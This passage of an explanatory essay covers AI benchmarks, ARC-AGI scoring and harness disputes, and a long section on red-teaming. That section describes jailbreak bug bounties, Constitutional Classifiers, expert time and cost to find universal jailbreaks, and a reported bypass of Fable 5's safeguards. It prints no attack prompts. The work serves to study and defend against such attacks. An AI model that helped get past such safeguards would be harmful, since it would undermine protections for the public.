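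Training on the random samples usually worked better than training on the questions that had fooled the model, which suggests that the failed attempts are worth keeping. Workers learned what the model was good at and avoided it. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 that fooled BERT. Models trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore saw few examples of this common type.

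### How these findings fit together

The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues found a gain on new statements about passages the models had trained on, but none on outside tests, which Kaushik and colleagues mainly used. Neither group found that adversarial data made models better in general.

The 20-round experiment also collected far more data per passage, ending with about 700 verified statements for each, while the randomised study trained on about 3 questions per passage from a single round. In the early rounds of the 20-round experiment, ordinary writing also gave better results. Difficult examples may be more useful for filling a model's remaining gaps than for teaching it the basics. It would be hard to check whether enough rounds would reverse the randomised study's result, because collecting 700 examples for each of the 3,412 passages in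 the BERT training set would have taken about 2.4 million examples.

The theory is also consistent with the 20 good rounds, because progress can happen without being guaranteed. Unlike in the formal model, Wallace and colleagues trained one model on all the verified statements, including those that hadn't fooled any model, which probably helped it keep its earlier skills. They stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was starting to level off, so the experiment gives little reason to expect much more improvement from another 20.

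### The rising cost of a failure

Even if the cycle keeps working, each failure costs more to find:

cost per verified failure = cost of writing and checking an attempt ÷ share of attempts that are verified failures

In the first round of Adversarial NLI, 18.3% of examples were verified model errors, so at about $1 per example, each verified error cost about $5.50. In the second round, the rate fell to 8.1% and the cost rose to about $12. If the rate fell to 1%, each verified error would cost about $100.

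The cost of each attempt also tends to rise. Wallace and colleagues estimate that a statement in the dynamic arm cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check. The checkers also discarded 37% of the statements in that arm, compared with 30% in the arm with no model. The researchers still considered the adversarial data better value for training over many rounds, because models trained on ordinary data had stopped getting more accurate.

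Strong models also require more expensive writers. The prize fund for *Humanity's Last Exam* works out at $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions. This isn't directly comparable with $1 for a sentence about a Wikipedia passage, but online workers could no longer have written these questions.

*LiveClin* (2026), a regularly updated medical benchmark, reports that people working with AI wrote harder questions at lower cost than people working alone. However, an AI helper that resembles the models being tested may miss the same things they do.

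### Fresh questions on a schedule

Some benchmarks stay current without an adversary. *LiveBench* takes its questions from recent competitions, papers and news articles, and uses only those with answers a computer can check. A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art results, the organisers change about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test is replaced in about six months.

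New questions can reveal how much a model was relying on memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests web-searching agents with questions about recent and obscure facts. Without search, models got less than 2% right. With search, they scored far lower than on an older test that took people about as much work, and their ranking changed. On the older test, agents had often guessed an answer from memory and then searched to confirm it.

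A lower score on new questions doesn't always mean that a model had memorised the old ones. In medicine, its knowledge may be out of date, and *LiveClin* attributes the drop it found to both causes. A lack of decline is also hard to interpret. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to generate questions from research papers and found no systematic decline in scores after models' training cutoffs. It concludes that whether scores decline depends partly on how the questions are written. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which keeps adding new school exam papers, claims to reduce contamination but not to eliminate it.

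New questions don't keep a test hard either. *MathArena* (2025) tested models within hours or days of each mathematics competition, and warned that competitions with short final answers might saturate as early as 2026. A year later, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and 74% on research-level questions. MathArena still actively maintained only one of the benchmarks from its original paper, a set of problems that combine mathematics and programming. It had added proofs and research problems because newer competitions of the same kind weren't enough.

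The supply of new questions is also limited. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) points out that benchmarks built from real software bugs can grow only as fast as people write software and validate the tasks. It proposes generating new tasks from past bug fixes. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly as well as adversarial collection, but they recorded each benchmark's properties only once, so they couldn't measure whether refreshed tests last longer.

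The main difference from an adversarial search is that nobody is looking for the model's weak points. A competition setter writes problems for students, and a journalist writes about the news. If a model fails on 1 case in 800, as in the example above, a monthly batch of 100 random new questions has about a 12% chance of including such a case. Even then, one wrong answer would lower the score by a single point, and the organisers would have no particular reason to investigate it.

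## Is AI on a par with people once nobody can write a task it fails?

As models improve, task writers have a harder time finding failures and may eventually find none. The president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, counts that moment as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. In September 2026 a model scored 99.9% on the foundation's newest test, but the foundation said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

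### Two definitions of general intelligence

The president, Greg Kamradt, said in Scientific American's interview *AI's Achilles Heel* that AGI is here once people can't think of any more problems that humans can solve and AI can't. He added that AGI has not arrived as long as anyone can still find such a problem.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives a more formal definition, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 along with the first of the tests. The definition treats intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system already knew, how much relevant experience it has had, and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. By this definition, AGI is a system that learns new skills as efficiently as people do. If two people become equally good at a new card game, one after five hands and the other after five hundred,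 the first is the more efficient learner, unless that person already knew a similar game.

Prior knowledge matters in this definition because developers can "buy" skill, as ARC Prize puts it, with enough training data. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn anything else.

The two definitions usually agree, since a task that people learn quickly and AI doesn't is evidence against AGI under both. But a system that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person might still end up with no task it fails, and it would then meet Kamradt's definition but not Chollet's.

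### What the puzzles ask

In ARC-AGI-1, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid contains several hollow shapes, and the second shows the largest one filled in. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

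ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but used rules with several steps. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

The table draws on the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The 85% in the last row is the score ARC Prize required for the grand prize in its ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 competitions.

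| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Human time per task | about 30 seconds | about 5 minutes | usually a few minutes, at most about 20 |
| Check that people can do it | Two testers scored 97% and 98%, and solved everything between them | More than 400 testers, at least two of whom solved each puzzle | 458 testers, at least two of whom solved each game |
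| A model scored above 85% | December 2024 | by June 2026 | September 2026 |

The first version lasted about five years. Language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, then OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. A different kind of AI, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules, had already reached about 20% in 2020.

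The second version of ARC went unbeaten for nine months to a little over a year, depending on what counts as beating it. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles with a system built around GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The average person in ARC Prize's tests had scored 66%.

Some of this progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that developers had trained models on large numbers of them, deliberately or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the number code for colours in ARC puzzles (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. For the third version, ARC Prize therefore made the private games, whose results count, harder than the public games and different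 in kind.

It also began to score efficiency. For each level of a game, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, the middle result among the people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. At about five times as many it would get 4%, and ARC Prize stops the run. There is a small bonus for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. An overall score of 25% could therefore mean that a model played a quarter of the games as well as the baseline, or that it finished every game with twice as many actions.

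### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The next table shows how scores on the private games rose, with dates from ARC Prize's *Results* page. The standard harness is the software ARC Prize uses to give every model the game and carry out its moves. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the standard scores for the last three models after ARC Prize announced its annual results on 4 December.

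| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Highest score ARC Prize lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
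| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote compact rules for how each game worked and used them to plan its moves.

Only the strongest models have done this well. In October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4% and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. In ARC Prize's separate competition, the best ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.6%, and nobody has yet won the $700,000 grand prize.

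### The harness dispute

ARC Prize originally tested models with almost no harness. It told the model in the prompt that it was playing a game and should win, gave it no tools, and carried over only the model's own reply to the next turn. ARC Prize wanted to compare all models under the same conditions, and worried that scores obtained with a clever harness would measure the intelligence of whoever wrote the harness.

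Some evidence supported that worry. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game. The model could evidently read the grids and make the moves, but the strategy that helped on one game didn't help on the other.

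A later harness scored much higher. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), existing models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked the program against what had happened so far, and used it to plan their moves. The result is impressive, but it covers only the public games, which anyone can prepare for. ARC Prize itself has released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

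The complaint in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) was different. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple-looking games. Its researchers examined the model's attempts and found two problems with the official harness:

- **It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action.** The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh on each turn.
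- **It deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.** If each cell of the grid takes one character, that is room for about 42 frames. In a long game, the model lost sight of its early moves and what they had taught it.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

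Neither setting contains ideas about puzzles, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. Chollet accepts this point in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he calls general-purpose settings fair if all customers can use them and the developer did not design them for the test. Using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

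When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserved the model's reasoning between moves and compacted long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

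Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness and maximum effort. Constantin also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

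The objection is right, but the title goes too far, because most of the improvement in scores probably came from the model. With the standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. When GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help as Astra, it scored only 38.3%, even though ARC Prize had made the games easier.

The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness but trails it slightly on the highest scores listed. Using the same harness for every model still puts those trained to rely on their earlier reasoning at a disadvantage. ARC Prize now reports both results, which seems to be the best option available.

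The more generous harness is the right one for judging AI by Kamradt's definition of AGI. The human testers remembered their earlier moves, so a model that has to start afresh at each move is attempting a different task. In July, anyone applying this definition would have listed these games among the things AI could not do, although the models failed partly because of the harness.

### A network built to be hard

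The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has had a similar experience with hacking, a more dangerous skill. It builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can break into them. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

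The institute had secured the network and had not planted a way in. However, the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

The institute's hardest network no longer gives an upper limit on what the best models can do. A low score on it would have been reassuring only if the harness was good and the model used its full ability. If the institute had discarded the models' reasoning after every step, as ARC Prize once did, it might have reported that they were much less dangerous than they are.

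### Whose abilities count?

Kamradt's definition refers to problems that "humans can do", and ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. This is true of people as a group, but most individuals did much worse. Each game entered the test only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it had finished it on their first attempt.

ARC Prize published the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. People finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Most players failed in 15 of the 25 games, and in one of those only 2 of 14 succeeded. Some players may have run out of time, because each session lasted 90 minutes and covered several games. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

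If one capable person is enough to show that "humans can do" a task, no individual would meet the definition, because everyone is unable to do some tasks that other people can do. An AI could be better than almost everyone at almost everything and still not meet it.

AI had overtaken the average person on these games by September. Even with the less generous harness, Astra scored 62.7% on the harder private games, above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for people on easier ones.

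This standard also has to allow for some errors, because AGI may never arrive if a single wrong answer counts as failure. GPT-6.2 Astra gets about 4% of ARC-AGI-2 wrong, although people solved every puzzle in it. Kelly and colleagues found that even the best models occasionally fail simple tasks. Ten models from three companies all score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, more likely because a few puzzles are flawed or ambiguous than because all ten models have the same gap in intelligence.

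### Who has to search, and where?

Kamradt mentions both ARC Prize and "humanity in general", which are very different standards. ARC Prize is a small team with its own game studio. If it runs out of ideas for tasks that AI fails, the reason may be the team's limits more than AI's abilities. Humanity in general is the better standard, but nobody can check that everyone has run out of ideas.

The definition also doesn't say how long people must go without finding such a task. ARC Prize plans to release its next test in early 2027, about half a year after Astra's result. If AI counts as AGI whenever the known tasks run out, it could qualify in September and lose that status in the spring by failing the new test. We could require that no such task exists, but then we could never be sure that AI qualified, because someone might think of one later.

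The format narrows the search further. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". They last minutes, involve no other people and require no language. ARC Prize sensibly chose these limits to keep cultural knowledge from giving anyone an advantage. But a search confined to such games can't find failures at running a shop, settling an argument or repairing a boiler.

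The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, made a related point on the day of Astra's results. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the success impressive but not proof of AGI. He also predicts many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world, which the results on the games can't rule out.

To be checkable, the definition would have to settle these points in advance. For example, AGI could count as achieved if 100 independent designers, each with a year and a free choice of format, can't find a kind of task that most adults learn within an hour and that the system fails more than one time in ten. The numbers are arbitrary and people would argue about them, but they would at least know when the search was over.

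### How efficient is efficient?

The formal definition avoids the endless search, but someone has to decide which resources to count. A learner uses time, computing, energy and experience. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper counts only the actions taken in the game, a choice it calls "opinionated".

By that measure, Astra learns the games more efficiently than the typical successful tester, but it costs more. Its 99.9% run cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its testers about $130 per session plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to less than $20 a game at roughly nine games per session. Computing tends to get cheaper, so this gap may not last.

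Experience before the test is harder to deal with. Chollet's definition requires allowing for it, but the score does not account for what a model learned in training. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model would need fewer actions in a new one, and some of its apparent efficiency would be skill gained from that training. Making the private games unlike the public ones reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a developer can invent other games to train on. People also have years of experience with objects, puzzles and, often, video games, and nobody knows how to measure that experience and a model's training on the same scale.

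### Moving goalposts or a remaining gap?

ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4. In a September post, it said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes itself better. Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch the test in the first quarter of 2027 and to target the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

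To a sceptic, this looks like changing the standard for AGI each time AI meets it. ARC Prize designs its tests to be "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", so a low score at launch is partly a result of choosing tasks that AI finds hard, as it was for *Humanity's Last Exam*. ARC Prize can choose new tasks whenever AI catches up, so it can keep announcing that AGI has not arrived for as long as it can write such tests.

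ARC Prize has a reasonable reply. Before the third version came out, Kamradt said that success on the first would not amount to AGI. When ARC Prize launched the third, it said that a top score would not prove AGI. Chollet's definition has been the same since 2019. The new versions also test abilities that the old ones left out, such as exploring an unfamiliar place and working out what the goal is. If people can do these things and AI can't, there is a real gap between them, regardless of what anyone said about earlier tests.

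I find the reply convincing for the first three versions, but my one reservation is that the tasks have also been getting harder for people. The two testers of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, and people finished fewer than half of the public ARC-AGI-3 games they played. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since two testers don't represent the public, but they suggest that puzzles that are hard for AI and easy for nearly everyone are getting difficult to find.

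A test of invention may be too hard for most people, because few can come up with a new idea on demand. If only two testers in fourteen can do the tasks in ARC-AGI-4, a low score will show that AI falls short of some unusually inventive people, but it will be much weaker evidence about whether AI is on a par with most people.

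## How is red-teaming done, and what have large campaigns found?

Red-teaming is a search for harmful behaviour, and it works much like the search for puzzles that AI can't solve. Large campaigns have broken almost every system they tested, but the best-protected models now take experts hours or days to break instead of minutes. A few campaigns have ended without finding the failure they were looking for.

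Many campaigns look for jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to comply with a range of requests it is meant to refuse.

### Many people, many failures

Anthropic ran one of the first large campaigns in 2022. It paid 324 online workers to try to get its models to produce harmful replies, and they made about 39,000 attempts. The workers chose their own subjects and rated their own success. Models trained with human feedback, meaning people's ratings of their answers, became harder to break as they got larger, but size made little difference for the other models.

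In 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a much larger public competition. Participants tried to get 22 AI agents (models that can act through software tools) to break their rules, for example by leaking private data. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

That is only about 3%, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The real results were similar, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

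### A campaign from start to finish

Those two campaigns collected many kinds of failures, but a developer deciding whether its safeguards are good enough usually asks a narrower question. Anthropic did so in a bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the bounty in detail.

The bounty tested a defence made of two classifiers, separate AI systems that look for forbidden content. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the model's reply as it appears and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a written list of rules, the "constitution". The rules allow explanations of school chemistry, for instance, but not help with buying restricted chemicals.

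A campaign starts with a threat model, a description of the attacker, the harm they want to do and the means they have. In Sharma and colleagues' campaign, the attacker was someone without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This person would need detailed help with many steps and couldn't tell whether the answers were right. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a method that works only once or twice wouldn't give such an attacker enough help.

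Next, the organisers recruit testers. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to invite 405 people, including experienced red-teamers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

The organisers also decide what access the testers get. In the bounty, people prompted a working prototype and tried to get answers past the classifiers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker can also alter the model itself. A test that allows only prompts can't show how well a model resists that kind of attack.

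Organizers need to define success before red-teaming begins. Anthropic gave the testers ten forbidden questions and tied their pay to how many they got the model to answer. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

To judge the answers, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to write a marking scheme for each question, listing the points a detailed answer would contain. An automated grader then counted how many of these points each reply covered. If an unrestricted model's answer covered 12 points, a reply needed at least 6 to pass.

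The organisers also need a record of how long the testers searched. Sharma and colleagues did not record participants' hours directly, so they estimated them from usage logs and used participants' own reports to calibrate the margin of error. The estimate was 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeats an estimate on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. If everyone they invited took part, the average was about 12 hours each.

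After finding a jailbreak, testers often report it privately so that the developer can fix it before attackers learn of it. In 2025 the nonprofit FAR.AI found critical flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

### What the bounty missed

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak. Nobody got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. When Sharma and colleagues required a level of detail similar to the unrestricted model's, nobody got more than six answers. Testers did still extract some harmful information.

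Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent success to a programming error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens, or word fragments, after the classifier had flagged a reply. They didn't count it because the classifier had worked. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A system that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so a test that finds no jailbreaks means little unless we also know how many harmless requests the system refuses.

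Anthropic then built a version for everyday use. It based the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the prototype's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and limited the rules to chemical weapons. On automated tests, the new system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals of real users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

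In February 2025 Anthropic put the newer system online for a week and invited the public to break it. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The bounty tested a strict prototype covering four kinds of weapon, while the public demonstration tested a newer, much more permissive system covering one, with a different number of questions. The newer system may have been easier to break, so the demonstration doesn't show that the bounty's invited testers missed a universal jailbreak in the prototype.

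### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first retested the older design, in which separate classifiers checked the user's input and the model's output. Then they tried a single classifier that read each reply together with the request. To reduce computation, they next used a lightweight classifier to screen everything and a stronger one to examine whatever the first flagged.

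Bounty participants tried to get all three systems to answer eight target questions. In this table, a serious flaw is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| Design | Queries sent | Serious flaws | Flaws per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, at half detail |
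| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, at half detail |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None at full detail |

The second design seems about twice as good as the first, but that estimate rests on only two flaws. At the first design's rate, 226,000 queries would have revealed about four flaws, with a roughly one-in-five chance of two or fewer. Participants did take longer to find a universal jailbreak in the second design, reporting 100 hours for the only one, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four in the first.

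The third design is the most revealing. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the detail an unrestricted model would give. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The system had changed between the bounty and the 2025 public demonstration, but it was the same in this comparison, so the bounty participants had missed weaknesses that were already there.

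Cunningham and colleagues' final system adds probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes. It flagged only 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary traffic, and its safeguards used one-fortieth as much computing as the second design's. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got answers to all eight questions comparable to those of an unprotected model. This was the best result of any system they tested, but the testing took only about a third as many hours as the original bounty.

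### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is easier to understand than a count of flaws. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold rise in this time between two models. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes a rise of about this size in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

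The institute still broke every system it tested. Seven hours is less than a day's work for one expert, and others can reuse the jailbreak, at least until the developer blocks it.

Davies also found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. A single figure for a model may therefore describe only the subject its developer has worked hardest to protect.

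More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the progress to engineers' work on safeguards, so we shouldn't expect models to become safe from misuse simply by becoming more capable.

The time an expert needs to break a model also depends on the expert. Someone who has recently broken a similar model might need far less than 7 hours. If the experts give up after 100 hours, that figure is only a minimum for people like them.

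### Cost to break

FAR.AI measures money instead of time and automates much of the search. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The cost to break is the average amount an attacker would spend on random search before finding a universal jailbreak.

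| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The expert's choices made a large difference for the two weaker models. About 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so the cheapest model to break matters to everyone.

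The last two costs are statistical lower limits, because the search found no successful attacks on those two models. These limits also apply only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which a computer repeatedly tries a prompt on the model and adjusts it according to the result, because they cost far more to run. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the search omitted some of the methods most likely to break these two.

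The automated judges may also have undercounted successes. Timm and colleagues compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 attempts. The judges wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the failed attempts but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology.

These misses matter because of the 75% rule. If a biological jailbreak works on every request but the judges miss a third of the successes, it scores 67% and doesn't count as universal. The real effect is probably smaller for a very strong jailbreak, since judges may mostly miss borderline answers, but a count of zero for biology is still weaker evidence than it looks. Even the expert's search found no universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, while its predecessor had ten.

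None of this casts much doubt on the ranking. The same judges found hundreds of jailbreaks in two models and none in the other two, and the gap in cost was more than 50-fold even for Gemini. FAR.AI itself says that withstanding its tests is "not a certificate of safety".

### How developers describe a clean result

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that reports the model's abilities and risks. The cards for Anthropic's Fable models show how much the wording matters.

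When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that testers had found no universal jailbreaks. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether testers had found partial ones. They had found some, and the system card gave more detail. SC Media reported that over 1,000 hours of red-teaming had produced a handful of successful jailbreaks, and Anthropic wrote in the card that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

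A hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Two days after the launch, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The government imposed export controls the next day, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, agreed that the government had overreacted. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's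 Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness".

On this evidence, Amazon found a narrow bypass, and Anthropic's original statement about universal jailbreaks was still true. But that statement didn't settle whether the model was safe enough to release, since the government shut the model down over a different kind of failure.

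Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The controls ended on 30 June, when the company wrote that "no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 have been discovered at the time of writing".

For the next model, Anthropic changed the standard. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, the company writes: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". The wording probably refers to a scale Anthropic had proposed that summer for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five bands: none, low, medium, high and critical. A jailbreak scores higher if it:

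- gives attackers abilities they couldn't get from other tools
- works on many kinds of task
- takes little effort to turn into an attack
- is easy to find or already public.

If "critical" has that meaning, the sentence does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks, and a reader would need to know how many of those the testers found. The sentence also describes what Anthropic found and does not guarantee how the model will behave.

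A jailbreak's severity score can change even if the safeguards don't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, this would have been a severe jailbreak, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Judging a jailbreak by the harm it adds is reasonable, but as rival models improve, a developer's jailbreaks may get lower scores even if its safeguards are no better.

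A clean result depends on when a model was tested and which attacks were used. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's July tests, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got it to help with cyberattacks. One of the article's authors has researched universal jailbreaks and has a stake in the subject. Even if the report is right, it doesn't contradict FAR.AI's findings, which covered only a particular set of attacks.

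### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Many campaigns report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful output under a stated scoring rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that rates from different campaigns often measure different things, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean a safer model.

The number of tries is the most obvious problem. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

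1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

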